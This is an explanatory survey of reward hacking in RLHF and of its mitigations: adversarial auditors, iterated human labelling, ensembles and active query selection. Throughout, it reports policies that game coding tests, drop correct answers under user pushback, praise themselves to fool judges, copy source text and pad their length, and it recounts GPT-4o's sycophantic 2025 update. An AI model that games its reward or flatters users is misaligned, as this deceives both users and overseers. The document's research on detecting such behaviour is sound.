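Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared retraining with continuous checking. They trained an attack policy together with an auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates how likely a response is to have earned its score honestly. They then either retrained the reward model on the attacks or kept the auditor running to cut the reward of suspicious responses. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer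 when the user disagrees, and gaming means cheating on the tests for a coding task:

| Method | Sycophancy | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of an ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the new attacks | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor during training | 36.4% | 18.4% |

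Adv-RM was only slightly better than a plain ensemble. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that Adv-RM's two reward models share, and they call retraining a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. The auditor is their own method, and they checked its examples of good responses against task-specific measures of quality, so the auditor had information that Adv-RM did not.

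### Whether another judge can recognise the failure

All these methods assume that something other than the target reward model can tell a bad response from a good one. Bukharin and colleagues tested several possible judges on their attacks against public reward models. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the attack response was worse:

| Reward model attacked | Typical weakness | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
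|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish inside a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Missing punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Llama 405B missed most of the failures in the second row. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which required a language model to give the same verdict when the order of the responses was swapped. Beigi and colleagues found a smaller weakness when they gave GPT-4 good responses and exploits that the reward model scored almost equally. GPT-4 rated the good responses 0.78 on average and the exploits 0.34, while their auditor rated them 0.89 and 0.21.

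For Dynalize, the language model that writes the penalties also grades the final policies, which could favour the method. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same counselling conversations, and Dynalize's advantage was at least as large with both. They report no such check for creative writing, and no people rated the policies on either task.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a language-model judge, such as a bonus for self-praise, so they knew in advance which biases policies might exploit. Policies exploited the planted bias in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable judges, an agent that read the training outputs without access to the judge flagged all six runs.

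Planted biases are simple, though, and an outside judge can still share them. One policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while a policy trained without the bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. *Checking the Checkers* also describes policies that were trained against judges that reason before they score, and these policies' outputs fooled the stronger gold judge too.

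To reduce the bias of any single judge, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if three leading models from different developers all agree. It still treats their verdict as a stronger reference, not as the truth. Having people check Adv-RM's new pairs would be affordable, since each round adds only about 1,000.

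## Labelling the policy's own outputs: from early experiments to deployed assistants

Automatic searches find failures with little human effort, but they miss errors that the judging models also make. A developer can instead use on-policy queries, which ask people to compare the current policy's responses, then add these comparisons to the data and retrain the reward model. Iterated RLHF repeats this cycle, with each new policy generating the responses for the next round of labels.

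### Why the timing of a label matters

The reward models in the earlier example give a summary points for every extra word. If the original labels compare summaries of similar, modest length, they don't contradict this scoring. Once the policy writes summaries with 100 extra words, people can compare those with shorter ones and reject them. These new labels correct the reward model where the policy is exploiting it.

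Optimisation also makes a fault common enough to label. If a share p of the policy's responses contain the fault, two random responses differ in it with probability 2p(1 − p), and only such a pair gives a labeller the chance to reject it. Some illustrative numbers:

| Responses compared | Share with the fault | Useful pairs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the starting policy | 0.1% | 20 |
| Both from a partly optimised policy | 30% | 4,200 |
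| Both from a heavily optimised policy | 95% | 950 |
| One from the starting policy, one from the heavily optimised one | 0.1% and 95% | about 9,490 |

Labels on the starting policy's responses do little to correct the fault. Labels on only the latest policy's responses also become less useful once nearly every response shows the bad habit, because most pairs then contain two responses that share it. Mixing responses from different stages of training helps.

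### Continuous labelling in 2019

Models before 2025 were far weaker than today's, but current practice still resembles the practice of that period. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two, the policy continued a passage from a book in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. Labellers picked the best of four responses to each prompt.

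In the offline version of the experiment, labellers saw only the starting model's responses. In the online version, they went on labelling the current policy's responses while PPO was running. Training lasted 2 million episodes, each consisting of one response and its score. Before episode n, the team required a total of

N₀ + (N − N₀) · [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²]

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before PPO began and N is the final total. Under this schedule, half of the new labels arrive in the first 29% of training and three quarters in the first half. If the labellers fell behind, training paused.

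The team trained the reward model once before PPO and 19 more times during it, at evenly spaced label counts. Each time, they started again from the original language model and made a single pass through all the labels collected so far.

They then asked people to choose between policies trained with the same number of labels:

| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
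| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Online labelling made no real difference to the style tasks but seemed to help with summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this is because the style tasks need very little data, and 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. A reward model can probably learn what a happy sentence looks like from the starting model's responses alone.

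The summarisation result is less certain than it looks. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts instead of 64%. More importantly, training runs varied widely, and human labels were too expensive for many repeats. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. If chance can make a policy trained with twice the data look worse, it could also explain much of the online policy's lead.

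### Weekly rounds in 2022

Anthropic tried a slower cycle on a much larger assistant, with 52 billion parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team's reward models had become less reliable at high scores. The team split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of the models. The two models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The team attributed this to having too few comparisons between very good responses.

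To fill that gap, they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers talk to it and choose between two responses at each turn. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, then trained new reward models and policies. They repeated this about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness. They already had 44,000 from the assistant before reinforcement learning, and 52,000 from responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16.

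The new data extended the top of the quality range, at least according to the final reward model, which scored the latest policies' responses highest. But the model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 74% for the original assistant's responses to 70% for best-of-n responses and 67% for the latest policies' responses. This lower accuracy is a reason to collect more labels on good responses, but people probably also find such pairs harder to judge, so each label may be less useful.

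To separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on the 44,000 original comparisons and another on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. However, a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, so the result supports labelling better responses in general and does not isolate the effect of weekly updates. The team also suspected that their crowdworkers had improved during the project, which could have made the later labels better.

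The updates did not end overoptimisation. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies still did not match the reward model's predictions during training, and distribution shift accounted for a significant part of the mismatch.

Bai and colleagues also worried that each round could yield narrower data than the last, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike. They partly addressed this by deploying several versions of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds. By the arithmetic above, this also keeps pairs in the data where only one response has a newly learned fault.

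The weekly rounds covered only helpfulness. In the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful of its two responses, which steered conversations towards increasingly harmful answers. The data therefore contained few examples of an excellent reply to a dangerous request. Policies from an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Labels on a model's own outputs are of limited use if they mostly cover harmful replies while training moves the policy towards harmless ones.

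### InternLM2's two speeds

InternLM2's developers, whose focal loss gives more weight to hard pairs, ran three rounds of reinforcement learning in their 2024 project and made both fast and slow corrections to the reward model.

The quick correction dealt with known exploits. After each round, the developers looked for a pattern of reward hacking and built preference pairs that displayed it, matching early responses from the round with late ones. They reported that adding 20 to 100 such pairs to a dataset of up to 2.4 million largely stopped the reward model from rewarding that pattern. Their focal loss may have given these few pairs more influence in training.

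The slower correction was meant to improve general accuracy on high-scoring responses. Professional annotators compared the model's responses from before reinforcement learning, early in PPO and late in PPO. Labelling took so long that each round used only the labels ready when it started, which might include none for that round's responses. Over the three rounds, the quick and slow corrections together added thousands of pairs.

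The developers did not publish a comparison with and without these corrections, so the figure of 20 to 100 pairs comes from their experience. It also applies only to the pattern the pairs show. The policy may start making other errors, as happened after Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model. This is a good reason to run the slower path as well.

### How developers refresh reward models now

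Meta has published the fullest recent account of iterated training in a deployed product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team filter the latest conversations for privacy and safety and take a varied sample. Trained annotators then compare alternative responses, and the team retrain the reward model on old and new comparisons. They leave out pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to score responses by those features.

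Four successive reward models from late 2024 show how badly an old one can do on new data. The table gives each model's accuracy on comparisons of the last response in a finished conversation:

| Newest labels in training | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
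| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model was right on 72% to 74% of pairs from the newest batch in its training data, but on only 56% to 62% of pairs from later ones. When annotators chatted with the characters live, accuracy on later batches was between 50% and 55%, hardly better than guessing. Retraining restored accuracy on the new batch and barely reduced it on the old ones.

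The policy's drift may be only part of the explanation. The September model did no worse on December's pairs than on October's, although gradual drift should have made it do worse on the later pairs. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. Users' conversations and the product were also changing over those months.

The twelfth version was overoptimised despite fresh labels. The reward model trained on user conversations rated the new version's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions had win rates between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. In a live trial, one measure of how much people used the characters hardly changed and another fell by 2.9%. The responses were also full of emojis. The team now treat a win rate above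 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%, which in effect limits how far the policy can move before the next round of labels.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both measures of use, which is evidence that the cycle works for its stated goal of increasing engagement. A character that people talk to more is not necessarily better for them, and these trials do not measure whether it is.

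Other developers update the reward model during a training run instead of waiting for the next version. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained partly with a generative reward model, meaning a language model that judges answers. The reward model favoured long answers. The developers tried to remove this bias before training the policy, using more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the reward model's design, but the policy often learned to write longer answers anyway. They therefore monitor length during reinforcement learning and recalibrate the reward model as soon as answers grow without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. This is much faster than a round of human labelling, but it catches only biases that the developers already know how to measure.

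When the policy works on problems with checkable answers, a program can also label its latest attempts, and the reward model then trains on those labels. No such program exists for tone or creative writing, and it is uncertain how much correcting a reward model's errors in mathematics improves its scoring of prose.

Some developers collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training an assistant after pretraining, uses a public reward model and adds a penalty for length. The reward model scores the policy's new responses at every step, but its parameters stay fixed. Reinforcement learning on current outputs is standard practice, while labelling those outputs is a separate and much more expensive step.

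### When the feedback carries the error: GPT-4o in April 2025

New labels bring the reward model closer to the judgement of whoever gives them, including their mistakes. OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users were rating the deployed assistant's own answers, but they sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

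The company called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces the company's first statement, gives a simpler cause, too much focus on short-term feedback.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

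The user trial was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal. People who enjoy flattery when they rate an answer will probably also enjoy it when they try a new model. Nie and colleagues found a related bias in Meta's data. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained to predict the ratings learned to favour flattery. It also scored clarifying questions too low, because users waited until the final answer to give a thumbs-up. The team therefore kept these predictions out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning.

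Paid labellers also make consistent mistakes. In the 2019 experiment, the summarisation policies became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". On news articles, 98% of the sentences in their summaries came straight from the source. Copying usually kept a summary accurate, and labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. They preferred these summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text because that was quicker than checking facts. Each retraining of the reward model then reinforced the copying.

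Similarly, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Further rounds with the same labellers and instructions would not correct such errors. Correcting them takes different instructions, more time per answer, or a check that does not depend on the labeller's impression.

### Delay and labeller time

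A policy can change faster than people can label its outputs. A developer can pause training until the labels arrive, as in 2019, but this leaves expensive hardware idle. The developer can also keep training with a reward model that is one round out of date, as InternLM2's developers did.

Continuous labelling also made mistakes harder to catch. Ziegler and colleagues relied on a contractor that mixed test questions with known answers into the work. These questions used the starting model's responses, so labellers could learn to recognise them as the policy changed. By the time the contractor identified a careless worker, some of that person's labels might already have trained the reward model. A programming error once reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept. Labellers gave sexually explicit text the lowest ratings, which the reversed sign turned into the highest rewards,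 and by morning the policy was producing only explicit text.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that working in batches would be better: collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it, optimise the policy and only then collect more labels. This leaves time to check the labels and find bugs, and lets the developer choose which outputs are most worth labelling, but the reward model goes longer without correction. Anthropic's weekly rounds and Meta's roughly monthly batches both follow this pattern. Researchers can use a gold model to test how many rounds are worthwhile without paying for human labels.

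Labelling takes many hours even on a modest scale. If each comparison takes two minutes, the 22,000 from Anthropic's weekly rounds would take about 730 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work for four people. Developers pay for more hours than this, because labellers also answer test questions and do some work that is later discarded.

Having several people label every pair multiplies the cost, and Meta's data suggest that this is often unnecessary for training. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair matched the annotators' choice on 71.0% of the unanimous test pairs. A model trained only on unanimous pairs matched it on 70.9%, although its labels had cost three times as much to collect.

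The extra labels were worth the money for testing. Training appeared to raise accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when accuracy was measured against single labels, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. A developer relying on single labels might therefore have concluded that the new data had barely helped. Three annotators can still agree on the same mistake, and Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement than judgements of how engaging a reply is.

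## Four rounds of new labels in a simulated test

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used their scaling law to predict how much each extra round of labelling should add, and left testing the prediction to future work. In 2025, another team ran a test with a gold model in place of the labellers.

### The predicted value of an extra round

The law for reinforcement learning gives the gain in gold score as d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain per unit of distance is α − β log d, which shrinks as d grows, so the early part of a run is the most productive. Repeated labelling is a way of having that early part several times. The policy covers a distance of d/k, the developer trains a new reward model on fresh labels, and training continues from there. Each of the k rounds gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and together they gain

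R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This is βd log k more than a single run over the same distance. Take α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10 as illustrative values, and suppose that every round uses 1,000 labels:

| Rounds | Total labels | Distance per round | Predicted gain in gold score | Added by each further 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 5.4 | |
| 2 | 2,000 | 5 | 6.8 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 0.69 |
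| 8 | 8,000 | 1.25 | 9.6 | 0.35 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.4 points but needs twice as many new labels as the previous doubling. A developer who pays a fixed price per label will therefore want to stop after a few rounds, even if the formula is exactly right.

The extra rounds help in this example even though the single run has not begun to overoptimise. With these values, its gold score would not peak until d reached about 55. The extra rounds help because the policy covers more of the distance where the gold score rises steeply.

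The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, so four rounds of 2.5 leave the policy at a distance of 10 from where it began. KL is the square of the distance, so each round covers 6.25 nats but the total is 100 nats, not 25. Gao and colleagues based the assumption that distances add up on their own runs, where KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

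They also warn that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. In the same example, it predicts a gain of 19.2 points after a thousand rounds, and the predicted gain rises without limit as rounds are added, because the underlying law has an infinite slope at the start.

The formula also doesn't show how to divide a fixed number of labels between rounds. Splitting 4,000 labels into four rounds leaves only 1,000 for the first reward model, about half the minimum that proxies needed in the 2022 experiment. With α and β held constant, the formula doesn't account for this shortage.

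### The experiment

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better one. The team trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels, starting from the same base model each time, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it with a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001. They later repeated several comparisons with 160-million-parameter reward models.

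They varied three things:

| Decision in each round | Options |
|---|---|
| Which preference pairs train the reward model | The newest 1,000, all pairs so far, or a sample of constant size from all rounds |
| Which reward models supply the reward | The newest, the mean or minimum of all so far, or a single model with their averaged weights |
| Where the policy starts | The original policy, the latest policy, or a blend of the last round's starting and final weights |

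Most results are averages over eight training runs with different random seeds. One run of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and scoring the outputs with the gold model took another 18. The models are tiny by current standards, but a larger policy would have made it hard to run so many combinations and repeats.

### Old labels are worth keeping

Training on all the pairs collected so far gave the best policies, and their lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats from the original policy. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score of first-round policies fell below zero, but after four rounds it stayed positive at those distances, whichever pairs the team had trained on.

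A later reward model might be better for two reasons, which *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates in its theory. More labels improve the reward model's fit to the kind of response in its training data. Labels on responses closer to the current policy's reduce the mismatch between that data and the responses the reward model has to score. The theory gives no rule for trading one against the other.

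 REPLACED

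## Estimating uncertainty cheaply and choosing what to label

Repeated rounds of labelling keep a reward model up to date, but many of the labels may only confirm what it has already learned. A developer could save labellers' time by asking only about responses whose scores are in doubt. This requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which can also be used to lower doubtful scores during policy training, as in the penalised ensembles described earlier. A full ensemble provides this estimate but takes several times as much compute as a single model, so researchers have looked for methods that need less.

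### Substitutes for a full ensemble

A reward model's pretrained network produces a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its head turns the embedding into a score. The kind of ensemble that takes the least compute puts several heads on one network.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three linear heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter network and used the lowest score as the reward. Under PPO, gold scores rose and then fell with a single reward model, but with the three heads they held up about as well as with three separate reward models. The shared network needed one pass through the preference data, while each separate model needed three. PPO also took less memory and time with the shared network than with the separate models.

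Low-rank adapters allow more variety among ensemble members. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and training changes only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. Each member has its own adapters throughout the network, so members can differ in how they process a response as well as in how they score it.

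Dropout needs only one trained model. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, and repeating this with different selections gives a spread of scores for the same response.

A Bayesian last layer calculates the uncertainty directly. If z is a response's embedding, and z_w and z_l are the embeddings of the winner and loser in a training pair, the uncertainty of the score is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ(z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ + cI.

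The sum runs over all training pairs, I is the identity matrix and c is a small positive constant. Suppose embeddings have two features, c = 1, and the responses in each of 100 training pairs differ by 1 in the first feature and match in the second. The uncertainty is then 0.10 for a response with features (1, 0) and 1.00 for one with features (0, 1), because the comparisons provide no information about the second feature. The labels don't appear in this version of the formula, so 100 contradictory labels reduce the uncertainty as much as 100 consistent ones.

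All four methods start from one pretrained network, so they need less compute to measure disagreement but do not remove the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained network, then average their weights into a single model. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a model that performs badly. Averaging works here because models that share their pretraining remain "linearly mode connected", meaning that models on the straight line between their weights also perform well.

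The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. In a summarisation experiment, Ramé and colleagues found that a policy trained against it beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. They also report that the averaged model is more reliable under distribution shift and when the labels are inconsistent.

Averaging the weights of linear heads on a fixed network gives exactly the average of their scores. In a deep network the results can differ, but the merged model still produces one score and no measure of disagreement. It can replace the plain mean of an ensemble, but it can't penalise responses that the original models score differently or identify those that most need a label. Weight averaging also depends on shared pretraining, so it can't use the differently pretrained models that made the best ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

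| Method | Passes through the large network per response | Measures uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | One per member | Yes |
| Several heads | One | Yes |
| Low-rank adapters | One per member | Yes |
| Dropout just before the last layer | One | Yes |
| Bayesian last layer | One | Yes |
| Averaged weights | One | No |

### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

Most studies of uncertainty in reward models test only one method. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four under the same conditions: 20 small heads on a fixed network, eight low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 random selections of units, and a Bayesian linear head. The dropout version uses the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy as its score.

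Some of the starting networks were Qwen3 general language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The others were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that another team had already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout needed more computation, so the comparison covers them only up to 4 billion parameters. The models were trained on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested on RewardBench.

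Each method gives a range of plausible scores for a response. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. Let w be the share of pairs ranked correctly, CT the share ranked confidently and correctly, and CF the share ranked confidently but wrongly. The comparison combines them as

CT/(w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF/((1 − w) + 0.2w).

For a model with w = 80%, CT = 50% and CF = 4%, the result is 0.48. If CF rises to 10%, the result drops to 0.32. At this accuracy, one confident error offsets about 2.3 confident correct answers.

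The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the small heads beat it on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the network fixed did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from a general Qwen3 model. With Qwen3, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, whose training also changes the network. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, partly because larger models were more often confident when they were wrong.

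Part of the Skywork models' advantage probably comes from the 26 million extra preference pairs rather than a better measure of uncertainty. Still, a developer who wants to estimate uncertainty with little compute has good reason to start from an existing reward model, which most earlier work did not do.

To assess the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning, *RewardUQ* did not optimise any policy against these reward models. A method could therefore rank well on RewardBench's fixed responses and still be confidently wrong about the unusual responses that an optimised policy produces.

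### How query selection works

Active query selection uses disagreement within the ensemble to choose which pairs of responses to label next. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each ensemble member predicts, for every pair, the probability that a person would prefer the first response. Labellers then compare the pair on which these predictions vary most. The developer adds the labellers' answer to the data, updates the reward model and repeats the process with new prompts.

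Disagreement between ensemble members is different from a prediction close to 50%. Suppose three members all give the first response in a pair a 50% chance of winning, but for another pair they give 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is 50% in both cases, so a single model might treat the pairs alike. The first pair may be a tie, in which case another label would add little information. For the second pair, at least two members are wrong, and a label helps to show which. The members' scores don't need a common zero point for this comparison, because each probability depends only on the difference between two scores from the same member.

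*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least disputed pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most disputed was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would show only a preference about wording.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to reward models that grade each step of a solution. The method skips examples on which several heads are confident and sends the rest to an expensive reasoning model for labelling.

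### Evidence on the number of labels saved

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested several selection rules with ten small heads on Gemini Nano, a small Google model. For each prompt, Nano wrote 100 responses, and a rule chose two of them. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the human labeller. To measure progress, they used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 new responses and estimated how often the simulated labeller would prefer it to an ordinary response from Nano.

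Choosing the most disputed pair worked very well at first but later fell far behind a rule called double Thompson sampling. This rule picks one head at random and takes its highest-scoring response, then does the same with another randomly chosen head, and sends the two responses to the labeller. A small example with two heads shows the difference:

| Response | Score from head 1 | Score from head 2 |
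|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| C | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The first head gives A a 73% chance of beating B and C a 12% chance of beating D, while the second gives 27% and 88%. The heads therefore disagree most about C and D, although both already rate these two far below A and B. Double Thompson sampling instead selects A and B for labelling, the comparison that determines what the policy should write. It is also well suited to finding reward hacking, because an overrated response tends to be at the top of at least one head's ranking.

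Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 randomly chosen pairs of responses with about a tenth as many labels, and the saving grew with the amount of data. However, the policy that wrote the responses never changed, so the experiment did not test whether choosing pairs this way keeps a reward model accurate as a policy learns to exploit it.

Asghari and colleagues, from the same group, did update the policy. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with 100 small heads, which added less than 5% to its size. Each time, the labeller received the pair among 16 responses that the heads disagreed on most. After every 64 simulated labels, they updated the reward model and the policy. Fewer than 20,000 labels collected this way matched the result of 200,000 labels on the original policy's responses.

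This tenfold saving comes from the whole training method. Besides choosing disputed pairs, the method labels the latest policy's outputs, updates both models continuously and adds a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevents a collapse that the team saw in earlier online methods. They found that choosing disputed pairs worked better than choosing random ones in the same online setting, but the tenfold figure does not show how much of the saving comes from that choice. They also project a thousandfold saving, with a million labels matching a billion labels on the original policy's responses, but this projection extends fitted curves far beyond the experiment.

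The later method went back to choosing the most disputed pair, which may seem odd. One possible explanation is that its 16 candidates came from a steadily improving policy, so fewer labels would be wasted on poor responses. The two experiments are not enough to confirm this explanation or rule it out.

In both, the simulated labeller also judged the final responses. Each label therefore always moved the reward model towards the standard used in the test, which is not guaranteed when people give the labels.

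### Why disputed pairs may be noisy

In the first test on human comparisons of text, Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons with a reward-model ensemble did not produce a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing them at random. The ensemble chose 4,096 comparisons from a dataset of about 93,000 pairs of summaries, picking each from 16 random candidates. Over five training runs, the result held for all three selection methods they tried: picking the pair the ensemble's members disagreed on most, picking the pair with a prediction closest to 50%, and a version of Thompson sampling.

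They suspected noise as well as the similarity of their ensemble members. The noise varied greatly from pair to pair, and a prediction could be near 50% simply because people disagreed.

The amount of noise alone cannot explain why the 2024 experiment succeeded. Its simulated labeller gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. The experiment also differed from Gleave and Irving's in how it chose pairs and how it tested the result. A hundred fresh responses form 4,950 possible pairs, far more than 16 existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving acknowledge that choosing from existing data may understate the benefit. They also measured accuracy on ordinary pairs, where learning to rank the very best responses improves the score little.

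Measuring disagreement by probabilities also favours close pairs. Suppose two members disagree by one point about the gap between two scores. If they put the gap at −0.5 and 0.5, their probabilities are 38% and 62%. If they put it at 2.5 and 3.5, the probabilities are 92% and 97%. The variance of the probabilities is about 28 times as large for the close pair. The rule therefore tends to choose pairs on which human labels are least reliable.

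Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use a different measure, Fisher information, which estimates how much a label would narrow down the weights of the last layer. For a reward model with a single feature and a weight of 1, the information from a pair whose responses differ by d in that feature is d²P(1 − P), where P = σ(d) is the predicted chance that the higher-scoring response wins:

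| Difference d | P | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5.0 | 99% | 0.17 |

Comparing nearly identical responses reveals little about the weight, and the result of comparing very unequal ones is almost certain in advance, so the best pairs lie in between. With many features, two responses can have similar scores and still differ in informative ways, so Shen and colleagues combine moderate score gaps with broad coverage of the embedding space. They report good results across several open models and datasets, and further gains from comparing responses to different prompts.

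### When random selection does as well

Results outside language modelling also suggest that human labels make selection harder. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods on control tasks. With simulated labels, the paper's own active method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks. With crowdsourced human labels, active query selection did not beat random selection for any method.

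*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared active and random selection on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. It used online DPO, which labels the current policy's responses and trains the policy on them directly. Reward models or GPT-5 models supplied the labels. Active selection gave no consistent gain over random selection on harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

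Active selection did help where training was prone to collapse. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness on labels from one of the reward models, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points because some runs collapsed. Active selection hardly changed the average. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger models.

This is only limited evidence against choosing disputed pairs, because Oh and colleagues tested a different rule, which used no ensemble. They first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. But their explanation for why random selection did well would apply to other rules too. The current policy's responses are already relevant to the next update, and a capable model may need only a modest change in style, so it can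 learn most of what it needs from a random sample of those responses.

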